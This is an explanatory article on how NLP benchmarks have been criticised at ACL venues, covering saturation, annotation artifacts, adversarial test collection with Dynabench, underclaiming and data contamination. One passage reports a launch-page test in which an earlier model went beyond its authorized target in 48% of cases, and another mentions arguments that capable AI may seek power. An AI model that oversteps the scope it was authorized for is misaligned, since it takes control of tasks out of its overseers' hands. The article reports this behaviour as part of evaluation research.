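# Benchmark critique and data contamination debates at Association for Computational Linguistics venues

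## What benchmark scores are meant to show, and why researchers came to doubt them

In natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, a benchmark is a fixed dataset and a scoring rule for measuring how well a model does a task. Researchers use the scores to compare systems, and companies cite them to tell the public what a new model can do and how safe it is. Since the late 2010s, many people in the field have argued that the scores often do not show what readers think they show.

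Much of that argument took place at the venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main scholarly society. These venues are the conferences ACL, NAACL (North America), EACL (Europe), AACL (Asia-Pacific) and EMNLP (Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing), their Findings volumes of additional papers, and the workshops that meet alongside them. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) recall in *Dynabench* that language processing had long measured its progress on shared datasets that gradually became accepted benchmarks. The ACL venues had published many of those datasets. The critics had often built benchmarks themselves. Samuel Bowman of New York University, for example, helped create SNLI, GLUE and SuperGLUE, three of the best-known benchmarks of the period, and co-wrote several of the papers that exposed their weaknesses.

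Later disputes centered on a few projects. Dynabench, presented at NAACL in 2021, is a platform where people write test examples meant to fool a model. The GEM workshops, which began the same year, cover how to score generated text, and the 2024 CONDA workshop focused on test data that appears in training data.

### From a score to a claim

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, distinguish a task from a benchmark. A task is a language skill that a model should show in some input-output format, such as multiple-choice questions about a passage. A benchmark applies the task to one kind of text, with a specific dataset and metric, such as accuracy on a particular sample of passages from English personal narratives.

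*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), for example, describes the General Language Understanding Evaluation, a benchmark of nine English tasks. These include judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a film review is positive and whether two questions mean the same. Each task has training data, from which a model learns, and separate test data, on which developers run the finished model. They upload the model's answers to a website that scores them. For several tasks, it scores them against labels that nobody outside has seen. Most tasks use accuracy, the share of correct answers. The overall score is the plain average over the nine tasks, so a task with 146 test items counts as much as one with 391,000.

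Validity is the degree to which a score measures the ability or property it is said to measure. Anyone who concludes that a model understands English because it scores 90 on a benchmark assumes that the test items represent English and that the model could not have answered them without understanding it. Bowman and Dahl say that if one system clearly beats another on a valid benchmark, that should be strong evidence that it is better at the task. They know of no simple test for validity and no general way to prove that a concrete benchmark measures an abstract task, so the benchmark's builders have to argue that it does.

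Safety claims have the same form. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for its September 2026 model, reports a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorized target. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. OpenAI presents this as a reason to delegate tasks with more confidence, but it is a good reason only if the test situations resemble those in which an agent would overstep in real use.

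Scores also depend on test conditions. The same page gives GPT-6 Astra 99.9% on the benchmark ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, measured 62.7% on its semi-private problems using its own standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

The choice of metric also affects what a benchmark score shows. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam above them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. The prompts come in families of four close variants, and when a model had to get a whole family right, the average for those five fell to 85.8%. Much of that drop is arithmetic, since four independent answers that are each 97% likely to be right will all be right about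 89% of the time (0.97⁴). Still, a reader would be wrong to take a score of 97% to mean that a model does the task reliably.

### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. GLUE reached this point quickly, with the average score rising from 70.0 when the benchmark appeared in 2018 to 83.9 on May 24, 2019. To find out how much room remained, Nangia and Bowman (2019) measured human performance in *Human vs. Muppet*. They gave crowdworkers short instructions and 20 practice examples per task, collected five answers to each of up to 500 test items, and took the majority answer. This produced a score of 87.1, which they called a conservative estimate. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) report in *SuperGLUE* that a model had reached 88.4 by early July.

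GLUE's builders did not think models had learned to understand English in a little over a year. The benchmark came with a separate diagnostic set of sentence pairs, which experts had built around particular phenomena such as double negation. On a correlation scale where 0 is equivalent to guessing, people scored 0.80 on that set and models scored 0.42. On some phenomena, the models were near or below chance.

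The team's answer was a harder benchmark. For SuperGLUE, released in May 2019, they invited proposals from the field, received about 30, and dropped the tasks on which BERT, Google's language model of 2018, left too little room for improvement. Eight remained. SuperGLUE lasted about nineteen months. On December 29, 2020 a single model from Microsoft averaged 89.9 against 89.8 for people, according to *DeBERTa* (2020). *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), a yearly survey of the field, added the caution that machines had not thereby passed people on every task. The scores by task bear that out (where a task has two metrics, the figure is their average):

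| Task | What the model must do | People | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Answer a yes/no question about a passage | 89.0 | 90.4 |
| CB | Decide whether a text supports a statement embedded in it | 97.4 | 96.1 |
| COPA | Pick the likelier cause or effect | 100.0 | 96.8 |
| MultiRC | Mark each candidate answer about a paragraph true or false | 66.9 | 76.0 |
| ReCoRD | Fill in a missing name in a news item | 91.5 | 94.3 |
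| RTE | Decide whether one text follows from another | 93.6 | 93.2 |
| WiC | Decide whether a word has the same sense in two sentences | 80.0 | 76.4 |
| WSC | Work out what a pronoun refers to | 100.0 | 95.9 |

People scored higher than the model on five of the eight tasks. The model's lead in the average depends on MultiRC, where it scored nine points higher than people. Without that task, people lead by 93.1 to 91.9.

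A saturated benchmark also stops being useful for ranking systems. Going from 98% to 98.1% accuracy removes one in twenty of the remaining errors, the same share as going from 80% to 81%. But Bowman and Dahl point out that reliably detecting the smaller gain takes about a hundred times as many test examples.

A high score alone does not show whether a model learned the task or passed the test without learning it.

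### Annotation artifacts: the case of natural language inference

An annotation artifact is an accidental pattern in a dataset that lets a model find the right label without doing the task. The classic case comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding how two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, relate. The label is *entailment* if the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise, *contradiction* if it is definitely not true, and *neutral* if it might be true.

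To build SNLI, a large inference dataset from 2015, researchers showed crowdworkers a photo caption as the premise and asked them to write one hypothesis for each label. One caption described a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The entailed hypothesis was that at least three people were on the dock. The neutral one was that the woman sold the sticks to help provide for her family, and the contradiction was that she was not taking money for any of the sticks.

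Since the label describes a relation between two sentences, it should be hard to predict from the hypothesis alone. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, a NAACL paper, by training a simple classifier on the hypotheses without the premises. The classifier, which treats a sentence as a bag of words and word pairs, found the right label for 67.0% of the SNLI test set, compared with 34.3% for a baseline that always guesses the most common label. On MultiNLI, a more varied dataset that is also one of GLUE's nine tasks, the classifier reached 53.9% on genres that occur in the training data and 52.3% on new ones, against baselines of 35.4% and 35.2%.

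Where did the clues come from? Gururangan and colleagues ranked words by pointwise mutual information,

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) · p(label) ) ],

which is high when a word and a label occur together more often than they would by chance. "Nobody", "no" and "never" pointed to contradiction, because negating something is the quickest way to contradict it. Generic words such as "animal" and "outdoors" pointed to entailment. Neutral hypotheses ran long, since workers made them by adding a purpose or a cause. Part of the blame probably lies with the instructions, whose sample answers turned two dogs in a field into "animals outdoors" and added "to catch a stick" for the neutral case.

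The classifier's success does not prove that better models used the same clues, so the team split each test set into easy items, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard items, which it got wrong. The strongest inference model they tried scored 86.5% on SNLI as a whole, 93.4% on the easy part and 72.7% on the hard part. They concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts. I̶t̶

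 is a fair reading, though some of the drop was bound to happen, because the hard part consists by construction of items on which the common clues are missing or misleading. And 72.7% on those items means that the model used more than the clues the simple classifier had picked up.

*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) reports that a model given only the hypothesis significantly beat the majority baseline on six of ten inference datasets, with the largest gains where people had written the hypotheses. Hypotheses written by a language model also contained clues to the label. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), a classifier trained only on SNLI's human-written hypotheses scored 72% on SNLI and 88% on a set generated by OpenAI's GPT-4.

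Deleting the easy items doesn't fix the problem either. Removing every contradiction that contains "no" makes the word a sign of the other two labels, which is a new artifact. The easy items are also correct, since a dog is an animal. Gururangan and colleagues attributed the problem to the mix of examples and suggested, among other remedies, that an adversarial system could flag overused patterns while workers write.

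### "Superhuman" scores and the people behind them

A claim that a model outperforms people also depends on how accurately human performance was measured. In the ACL position paper *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) examined the human baselines of SuperGLUE and of SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions on Wikipedia articles. By then the best systems outscored people on six of SuperGLUE's ten tests (the eight tasks plus two diagnostic sets).

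On almost all of these tests, models answered the full test set, while people answered only a small sample of it. People answered 500 of 3,000 items for RTE, 300 of 1,400 for WiC, and 100 for each task that the SuperGLUE team measured itself, which for BoolQ was 3% of the test set. A score of 89% on 100 items has a margin of error of about six points either way, which is larger than DeBERTa's 1.4-point lead on BoolQ.

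Human performance was also scored in different ways. Most tasks took a majority vote, WiC averaged individual scores, and the first version of SQuAD compared one arbitrary worker's answer with those of others, which probably understates what people can do. Pay ranged from $3.60 an hour on ReCoRD to $23.75 on the tasks that the SuperGLUE team ran. The pay is unknown for MultiRC, the task that put DeBERTa above the human average, and its answer key has errors, such as counting "Mass of the object" as a true answer and "The object's mass" as a false one in the same item.

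Models also have an advantage on questions with doubtful labels. Bowman and Dahl explain that a person reports her own judgment, while a model can learn from the training data which label annotators usually choose. Nangia and Bowman had already seen this in GLUE's question-matching task, where models beat people by more than 12 points on one metric. The models had 364,000 examples from which to learn the labeling convention, while the people had to guess it from 20. When Nangia and Bowman kept only the items on which all five workers agreed, the gap by which BERT trailed people across GLUE grew from 6.6 points to 10.2.

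Declerck and colleagues do not claim that people were better than the models. They write that nobody can claim that either without measurements under fair conditions. That seems right for the models they discuss, which date from 2023 or earlier. Low pay and little training lower the human score, but small samples can err in either direction, and a lead of a tenth of a point is too small to show which did better.

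### A hard benchmark saturates: FrontierMath Tier 4

Benchmark builders have since turned to questions that most people cannot answer, but these benchmarks saturate too. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, now lists GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam, all built to be difficult, under "legacy evaluations" on its methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

FrontierMath is a set of original problems written by expert mathematicians. Epoch AI, the research organization that runs the benchmark, says on its page *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* that a typical problem takes a researcher in the right area several hours and the hardest take days. Tier 4 contains the 43 hardest problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of an earlier version in autumn 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a score of 98% for GPT-6 Astra, about one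 problem short of a perfect score.

The two figures are not strictly comparable, since in June 2026 Epoch AI released an update that addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems. OpenAI also funded the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 problems in the earlier evaluation, along with their solutions. But the jump is far too large to be explained by corrections to the answer key, and the model had already helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, which supports the claim about its ability independently of the test. With GLUE, the evidence from outside the headline score counted against the claim about ability.

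Epoch AI's next benchmark, described in Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, consists of 68 questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved as of August 2026. A system must prove or disprove them within a fixed budget. The problems are written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check a proof, so the score does not depend on an answer key.

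## Dynabench and the dispute over adversarial test sets

Two papers at NAACL 2021 complained that models were saturating benchmarks full of annotation artifacts, but they disagreed about the remedy. Kiela and colleagues wanted people to keep writing new test examples that the best current models get wrong. Bowman and Dahl thought this would obscure the abilities a benchmark is supposed to measure, and they wanted researchers to repair ordinary benchmarks instead.

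### The case for Dynabench

Models that beat people on benchmarks kept failing simple examples, so Kiela and colleagues concluded that static tests overstate what models can do. They also objected that a standard test set comes from the same source as the training data, so its score describes the average case. They cared more about the worst case, which systems in critical roles have to handle when they deal with real people.

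Their method is adversarial data collection: people write examples that a given model gets wrong and other people get right. For natural language inference, a round on Dynabench runs like this:

1. The organizers train a target model on the data available so far and put it online.
2. An annotator receives a passage and a label, such as *contradiction*, and writes a hypothesis that fits the label.
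3. The model answers at once. If it picks a different label, the annotator has apparently fooled it and can explain how.
4. Other people check the example. If they side with the annotator, the error counts as validated.
5. The organizers add the new examples to the pool, train a stronger model on it and open the next round.

The inference task grew out of Adversarial NLI (ANLI), a 2020 dataset with three such rounds. Models of the time that scored above 90% on SNLI and MultiNLI scored no higher than 50% on ANLI's second and third rounds.

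Dynabench's main statistic is the validated model error rate, the number of confirmed model errors divided by all examples collected. The four tasks that opened the platform had these rates in 2021:

| Task | Rounds | Examples | Validated model error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference | 4 | 170,294 | 33.24% |
| Question answering | 2 | 36,406 | 33.74% |
| Sentiment analysis | 3 | 19,975 | 35.00% |
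| Hate speech detection | 4 | 41,255 | 43.90% |

For inference, that comes to 0.3324 × 170,294, or about 56,600 confirmed errors. Kiela and colleagues took the rates as clear evidence that language processing was far from solved. But the annotators were looking for errors, so a rate of 33% does not mean a model got a third of ordinary inputs wrong. The rate also depends on who the annotators are. The hate speech project used trained analysts while others used crowdworkers, and the platform's builders expected expert linguists to fool models much more often. They warned against comparing the rates across tasks because the models and interfaces differed.

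"Dynabench: Rethinking Benchmarking in NLP" answered several objections in advance and conceded a good deal. It acknowledged a real risk that people paid to trick a model may write sentences nobody would otherwise write. The Dynabench sentiment project therefore gave workers a sentence from a real review to edit, which produced more varied language than asking for a new one. The paper also recommended mixing adversarial data with ordinary data. In response to the objection that scores on a changing test are hard to compare, it noted that machine translation researchers already accept this limitation between different years of their main contest. It recommended testing each new model on all the earlier rounds and any good static test as well, in case the model has forgotten what older ones could do.

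An ANLI example cost about $1.00 to write and check, compared with $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MultiNLI, and the cost would rise as models became harder to fool. Kiela and colleagues hoped that each example would be more useful and that the tests might last longer. They could not fully answer the objection that examples aimed at current models may miss the weaknesses of later ones.

The platform grew quickly. *Dynatask* (Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues, 2022) reported 24 tasks, 38 rounds of collection, 5,595 crowdworkers and 559,229 examples. It also introduced software that let researchers set up a task with a short configuration file, where earlier tasks had taken months of coding. Dynabench became a general host for benchmarks, including static ones, and some of the newer projects involved no adversary. The organizers of a translation contest covering more than 10,000 language pairs,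 for instance, used it only to host and score models. MLCommons, an industry consortium known for its hardware benchmarks, has since taken over development from Facebook, with plans to host contests over the quality of datasets.

### "Different without being better"

Bowman and Dahl set four conditions for a good benchmark. A high score should imply that a model does the task robustly on the kind of text in question. The labels should be correct and unambiguous. The test should be large enough, or hard enough, to detect any difference that matters between models. It should also expose harmful social biases and give developers no reason to build biased models. They believed that no benchmark for a difficult, general language task met all four.

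They argued that collecting examples that a model fails does not help with these conditions and can undermine the first. Suppose models A and B each get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, with no overlap. On a benchmark made up of the questions A got wrong, A scores 0% and B scores 100%, although the two are equally good, because the benchmark includes none of the questions B got wrong. A developer could exploit this by training a new model only on text that was not in the training data of the adversary (the model used to select the questions), so that the new model makes different mistakes. This creates an incentive to build models that are, in their words, "different without being better". Selection also removes questions that test what the adversary already does well, even if those skills are essential to the task.

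Their alternative, a better static benchmark, has a cost of its own, which is the amount of data it takes to tell good models apart. The number of test examples needed, n, follows

n ∝ v / d²,

where d is the difference in accuracy and v is the variance of the results. The hundredfold figure that Bowman and Dahl give for a rise from 98% to 98.1% follows if the variance stays the same, because that rise is a tenth the size of one from 80% to 81% and 10² = 100. The figure is probably too high, since variance shrinks near the top of the scale. If each model answers a separate sample, v is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy. This falls from 0.16 at 80% to about 0.02 at 98%, and the increase is then roughly twelvefold. Even so, large test sets are expensive. By their optimistic estimate, 500,000 examples with ten labels each would cost over $1 million.

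They did see a use for adversaries in periodic contests, held alongside an ordinary benchmark, that compare how hard it is to find valid failures in each of several systems. This would remove B's unfair advantage, because people would attack B too.

The disagreement is about two questions of fact: whether a test built against one model is fair to others, and whether adversarial examples make better training data. The answers can differ, since a model may learn a lot from examples that would make a poor test.

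### Do adversarial tests rank models fairly?

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), Phang, Chen and colleagues, including Bowman, tested whether the choice of adversary changes how models rank. Most of their experiments used filtering, an automated method related to Dynabench's. Software converts each example into the adversary's internal representation, trains many simple classifiers on random portions of the data, and deletes the test examples that enough of them classify correctly. It repeats the training and deletion until few easy examples remain. The team filtered four datasets, two for inference and two for commonsense questions, using 18 models as adversaries.

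The filtered tests were harder. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MultiNLI set, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary (guessing gives about 33%). However, the models' ranking changed with the adversary. Nearly every model dropped several places when the filter used that same pretrained model, and none rose. Stronger adversaries also left in more of the examples on which the original annotators had disagreed, so comparisons depended increasingly on doubtful labels.

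Some of that instability is noise. When every model scores between 35% and 45%, a handful of answers can change their ranking. There is also much less evidence about tests written by people, the kind Dynabench collects. Phang and colleagues had only two such datasets and could compare only two of the target models with the rest. On the second and third rounds of ANLI, RoBERTa, the model that annotators had been trying to fool, scored well below chance. Most other models scored around chance, though the strongest models still scored highest.

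So the objection is well supported for filtering. For human-written tests, it shows that a model should not be ranked on a test written against it, but it is unclear how far the rankings of other models can be trusted. Researchers could settle this by having several groups of annotators write tests for the same task, each against a different model, and checking whether the remaining models keep their order. Phang and colleagues attribute the shortage of such datasets to the cost of writing them.

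### Does adversarial data train better models?

Kiela co-wrote both of the main studies on training data, and they point in opposite directions.

In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) ran a study with 984 workers and randomly assigned the 741 who wrote questions to three groups. One group tried to fool the BERT model, another tried to fool ELECTRA, and the third wrote questions with no model present. All three groups used the same Wikipedia passages, and writers earned $0.75 for five questions. Writers in the two adversarial groups earned another $0.15 for each question that fooled the model.

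The team then trained some models on adversarial data and others on the same amount of standard data. Training on adversarial data usually helped on other adversarial tests. On one aimed at RoBERTa, for example, a RoBERTa model got 21.9% of answers exactly right after training on questions BERT had answered incorrectly, against 12.8% after training on standard questions. The pattern mostly reversed on 12 datasets from other sources. BERT did significantly better with standard data on nine of them, and by more than ten percentage points on six. One of the exceptions across models was DROP, whose builders had also collected it adversarially. Adding the original training data narrowed the gap on several datasets but gave adversarial data no clear advantage.

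The study also suggests a cause. On a set of biomedical questions, BERT got 35.1% exactly right after training on standard data and 23.5% after training on questions that had fooled it. It got 30.3% after training on a random sample of all the questions the same adversarial workers wrote, whether or not they fooled it, so selecting only the successes made the data worse. Workers had apparently learned what BERT was good at and avoided it. Of 1,130 standard questions, 148 began with "when", compared with 50 of 1,130 successful adversarial ones. Bowman and Dahl had predicted this loss of coverage.

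That study covered a single round of collection, but the expected benefit of Dynabench came from repeating the process. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran 20 rounds, using an inference task small enough to make this affordable. Workers wrote hypotheses about only ten paragraphs. They wrote 550 per round in each of three conditions: with no model, with a fixed model, and with a model that the team retrained after every round. The team and five other researchers wrote about 1,000 test examples without a model.

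Standard data produced the most accurate model for the first four rounds, but its benefits then leveled off while adversarial data kept improving accuracy. After 20 rounds, the model trained against a constantly updated adversary made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on standard data, and the model trained against a fixed adversary fell in between. The adversarial examples also had more varied vocabulary and grammar and fewer artifacts, contrary to the worry about lost diversity.

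The two results are compatible. Kaushik and colleagues tested one round on unfamiliar kinds of text, while Wallace and colleagues tested many rounds on new sentences about the same ten paragraphs. Neither study shows whether many rounds would also help on unfamiliar text, which is what a developer would most want to know. An experiment with many rounds, a wide range of passages and test sets from other sources would answer that question.

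Theory also gives reason to doubt that more rounds always help. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, assume that developers can always train a model whose error on the current data is at most ε, and that annotators then find everything the model gets wrong. The next round's data include these errors. After three rounds, a majority vote of the three models has an error on the order of ε², if the initial data resemble the cases of interest. With ε = 5%, this is roughly 0.25%, ignoring constants.

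But the authors prove that in some cases the error of the vote stays at or above ε²/8, about 0.03% in this example, however many rounds follow. This happens because each model may still err on a small part of its data, which can include examples that earlier models got right. A more elaborate design, which runs the three-round process three times and takes a vote of the votes, reduces the error to the order of ε³ but needs nine rounds of annotation.

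This is a worst-case result, so progress will not necessarily stop after round three. Wallace and colleagues retrained a single model instead of taking votes, and adversarial data kept helping long after that round. But when Shirali and colleagues simulated the process on SNLI and on a set of images, the error leveled off above zero.

A more practical problem is that wrong labels accumulate. If some examples have random labels, no model can predict those labels, so the examples keep turning up as "errors" and fill a growing part of the dataset. Phang and colleagues saw something similar when strong adversaries selected the examples that annotators disagreed about.

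### Underclaiming

Even a fair adversarial test can mislead people about how capable models are. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021; ACL 2022), Bowman uses "underclaiming" to mean scholarly claims that imply current systems are significantly less capable than they are.

Scores on adversarial tests are easy to misread in this way. If a model makes any errors, someone can collect them into a test on which it scores 0%, and similar models will probably do badly too. The score would be the same whether the model fails on half of all inputs or one in a million. Someone could even build such a test for a careful human annotator from the examples on which she disagrees with the majority. Bowman concludes that absolute scores on these tests are meaningless as measures of capability. He found papers that cited ANLI results as evidence that language models ignore negation, without mentioning that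 annotators had written the examples to defeat a model.

The validated model error rate avoids the most extreme form of this problem because it also counts the attempts that failed to fool the model. For a safety claim, one confirmed failure can be enough. If a developer says that a system never reveals private data, a single valid counterexample refutes the claim, whoever wrote it and however long it took to find, but it does not show how often the system would fail in ordinary use.

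Old results are another source of underclaiming. In 2017, researchers showed that adding a distracting sentence to a passage could fool the best reading-comprehension systems. The strongest system they studied scored 39 on one version of this test, and a model from 2019 scored 69, yet later papers went on citing the 2017 result as a fact about current systems. Bowman also sampled ten NAACL 2021 papers that analyzed pretrained models. None covered a model released after summer 2019, and five studied only BERT. He proposed that anyone who reports a model's failure should state:

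1. what kind of model failed;
2. whether it is significantly less capable than the best current models in that area;
3. whether the test was set up to trick that model or a similar one.

Bowman thought hype could do harm, but he worried that researchers who play down what models can do, perhaps hoping to discourage harmful uses, will lose the trust of people who can see that the systems work. Those people may then ignore accurate warnings about bias. Governments and researchers also need to know what models can do now to prepare for what comes next. Bowman reviewed arguments that highly capable AI could be catastrophic, for example because it pursues power as a means to some harmless-looking goal. He considered none of them conclusive, but knew of no straightforward attempt to refute them that had succeeded. If the arguments are right, a field that keeps understating progress leaves society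 less time to develop safeguards and rules.

Forecasts made since then have mostly erred in the direction he feared. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. The public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

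Some people outside the companies also expected too much. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, checked their own scenario of very rapid progress, *AI 2027*, and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they predicted. A preliminary update in July 2026 raised this to about 75%.

This record supports the warning about being unprepared, but it does not show that papers on benchmarks caused the low forecasts, since people can underestimate a technology without having read about ANLI. Still, anyone who planned around the superforecasters' expectations has had less time to prepare than they thought.

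## Test data in training data: how much there is and how much it matters

Newly written test items, such as those Dynabench collects, have an advantage over old benchmarks because a model trained before the items existed cannot have seen them. Most benchmarks stay on the public web for years, and developers train language models on text from the web. Data contamination is the presence of a benchmark's test data, or close variants of it, in a model's training data. Researchers agree that it happens but disagree about how much it matters, partly because they count different things as contamination. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the field has no single definition.

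### Types of contamination

Sainz, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *NLP Evaluation in trouble*, a position paper in the Findings of EMNLP, use the word broadly and distinguish three types by what the model has seen:

- **Guidelines.** The model has seen the instructions that annotators followed. These are often free online even when the dataset itself is not, and they can contain detailed examples.
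- **Raw text.** The model has seen the text as it was before anyone labeled it. This matters most when the original gives away part of the answer. In MultiCoNER 2, a test of finding names in Wikipedia text, the links in the original pages help to show where a name begins and ends.
- **Annotations.** The model has seen the labels. If they come from the test set, Sainz and colleagues consider the experiment completely invalid. If they come from the training set, researchers can still compare the model with others that learned from the same labels, but they cannot claim that it does the task without examples.

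Test data can leak into a model at any stage. In pretraining, when a model learns from a huge mass of text, filters miss some test data. OpenAI acknowledged that a bug in its filtering script had let several benchmarks into GPT-3's training data. In fine-tuning, when developers teach the model to follow instructions, they increasingly use text written by other models, which may themselves have been trained on test data. After deployment, anyone who tests a closed model over the internet sends the test items to the company, which may train on them. Balloccu and colleagues surveyed such leaks in an EACL 2024 paper.

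### Register, prevent or measure

Sainz and colleagues worried more about research findings than about leaderboards. A scientist who tests a hypothesis with a contaminated model may publish a wrong conclusion and cause others to abandon a correct one. Their example was CoNLL-2003, a popular test of finding names in text. They presented evidence that three OpenAI models had been trained on it. Several preprints and at least one ACL 2023 paper had used it to evaluate such models. They asked the field to build a public registry of contamination cases with evidence for each, check for contamination in peer review, and flag published papers whose conclusions are affected.

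In *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* (EMNLP 2023), Jacovi and colleagues wanted to prevent leaks. Prevention comes too late for benchmarks that are already online, and it is hard to maintain for new ones. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes how people copy new benchmarks into code repositories, forums and derived datasets. Even benchmarks with restricted access can reach a model indirectly, such as through another model's output.

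In *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues, 2024), Dieuwke Hupkes of Meta and her co-authors first ask whether exposure to test data raises scores at all. They propose judging any definition of contamination by whether the items it flags give a model an undue advantage. A test item that occurs once among 1.4 trillion tokens (the words and word pieces a model processes) may give none.

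Sainz and colleagues hold that a leak of test labels discredits a result by itself, while Hupkes and her co-authors hold that a leak hardly matters for interpreting a score if it doesn't change that score. This second position is useful in practice only if someone can find the leaks and measure their effect.

### The CONDA database

The first Workshop on Data Contamination (CONDA) met at ACL in Bangkok on August 16, 2024. Hupkes gave a talk there on how much contamination there is and how much it matters. The workshop also ran a shared task that put the registry idea into practice. Volunteers submitted evidence that a training corpus or model was or was not contaminated with a given benchmark.

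Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2024), in *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task*, counted 566 entries from 23 contributors. The entries covered 42 contaminated sources (corpora or models) and 91 evaluation datasets, though the abstract mistakenly gives 91 as the number of sources. The 432 reports of contamination and 144 reports of its absence add up to 576, ten more than the stated total. Of the contamination reports, 317 concerned test sets.

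These numbers come from volunteers who reported what they happened to look for, and popular benchmarks attract more checks, so we can't infer that three quarters of benchmarks have leaked. Estimating a rate would require a random sample of models and benchmarks, with every pair checked in the same way. GPT-3 has the most reports of any model, with 24 test sets, but OpenAI had searched GPT-3's training data for benchmarks and published the results. A model whose developer published no such search can look cleaner than it is. An entry counts as contamination if any part of a dataset turned up, and the contributors used such different methods that the organizers call the evidence hardly comparable.

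The database is more useful for looking up a particular case. A researcher who plans to test a model on a benchmark can check whether anyone has already found a leak, though a missing entry does not mean the benchmark is clean.

### Searching the training data

Anyone who has the training data can search it for test items. The usual method looks for shared n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words or tokens:

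1. Mark every token of a test item that belongs to an n-gram also found in the training data.
2. Calculate the share of the item's tokens that are marked.
3. Flag the item if this share exceeds a chosen threshold.

This assumes that leaked items appear nearly word for word and that shared strings come from a leak. But leaked items can be paraphrased or translated, and unrelated texts can share stock phrases. Singh and colleagues, for example, found math problems that matched the training data only on harmless fragments such as "a mosaic with chips of".

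The results also depend heavily on the settings. For PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks, 67.9% of items had some overlap with the training data of Meta's first Llama models when *n* was 8, but only 33.8% when *n* was 10. Developers have used many different rules. OpenAI, for example, looked for runs of 8 to 13 tokens when it checked GPT-3, and for three random 50-character strings per item when it checked GPT-4. Singh and colleagues got the most consistent results by counting only the longest match in each item, which ignores scattered matches from unrelated documents.

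### Testing a model without its training data

Since companies keep the training data of most leading models secret, outsiders have to look for traces of test data in the models' behavior. One approach is to give a model the beginning of a benchmark and see whether it continues word for word. A long exact match is strong evidence of a leak, but failing to reproduce the text is weak evidence against one, because models often learn from text they cannot recite.

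Other tests use the probabilities that a model assigns to each token, assuming that these are higher for text it was trained on than for comparable new text. The tester needs comparison text that was certainly not in the training data but otherwise resembles the benchmark. If the two differ in style or difficulty, the tester may mistake that difference for evidence of a leak.

Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, tried to avoid the need for comparison text. Their method, CoDeC, measures the model's confidence in each item twice, once alone and once after another example from the same dataset. On a new dataset, the extra example usually helps, because it shows the model the format and vocabulary. On a memorized dataset it tends to get in the way. The contamination score is the share of items on which confidence falls:

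score = (number of items with Δ < 0) / (number of items),

where Δ is the average log-probability of the item's tokens with the extra example minus the average without it. On models with known training data, a dataset the model had seen outscored one it had not in 99.9% of comparisons. The unseen datasets were newer than the models, however, and came from different sources than the training data. Zawalski and colleagues also warn that a high score does not prove that a dataset was in the training data, because training on similar text can produce one too.

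*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested CoDeC and two other detectors on the harder problem of telling which part of a dataset a model had trained on. On four Pythia models, whose training data is public, CoDeC flagged all 16 samples of training data but also all 16 held-out samples from the same sources, so it did no better than always answering "yes". A rival method that compares the suspect data with clean text classified 28 of the 32 samples correctly, but it raised false alarms in other experiments where the comparison text came from a different distribution.

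Across 25 models, the three detectors were right in 201 of 335 cases, or 60%. That rate depends on the mix of cases, so it is not a general measure of accuracy, but it is far below the near-perfect results on easier comparisons. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that statistical detection cannot yet replace disclosure of the training data.

Detection is harder at larger scale. *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* (2026) cites evidence from Fu and colleagues, in the Findings of NAACL 2025, that signals of this kind may become much less informative at the scale of pretraining. Capable models also predict ordinary text well whether or not it was in their training data. In *Uncovering the Tells*, Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) built a version of the confidence test that needs only a model's output. It worked well on 11 older open models but gave no clear or reliable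 reading on any of five much larger models from Anthropic, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

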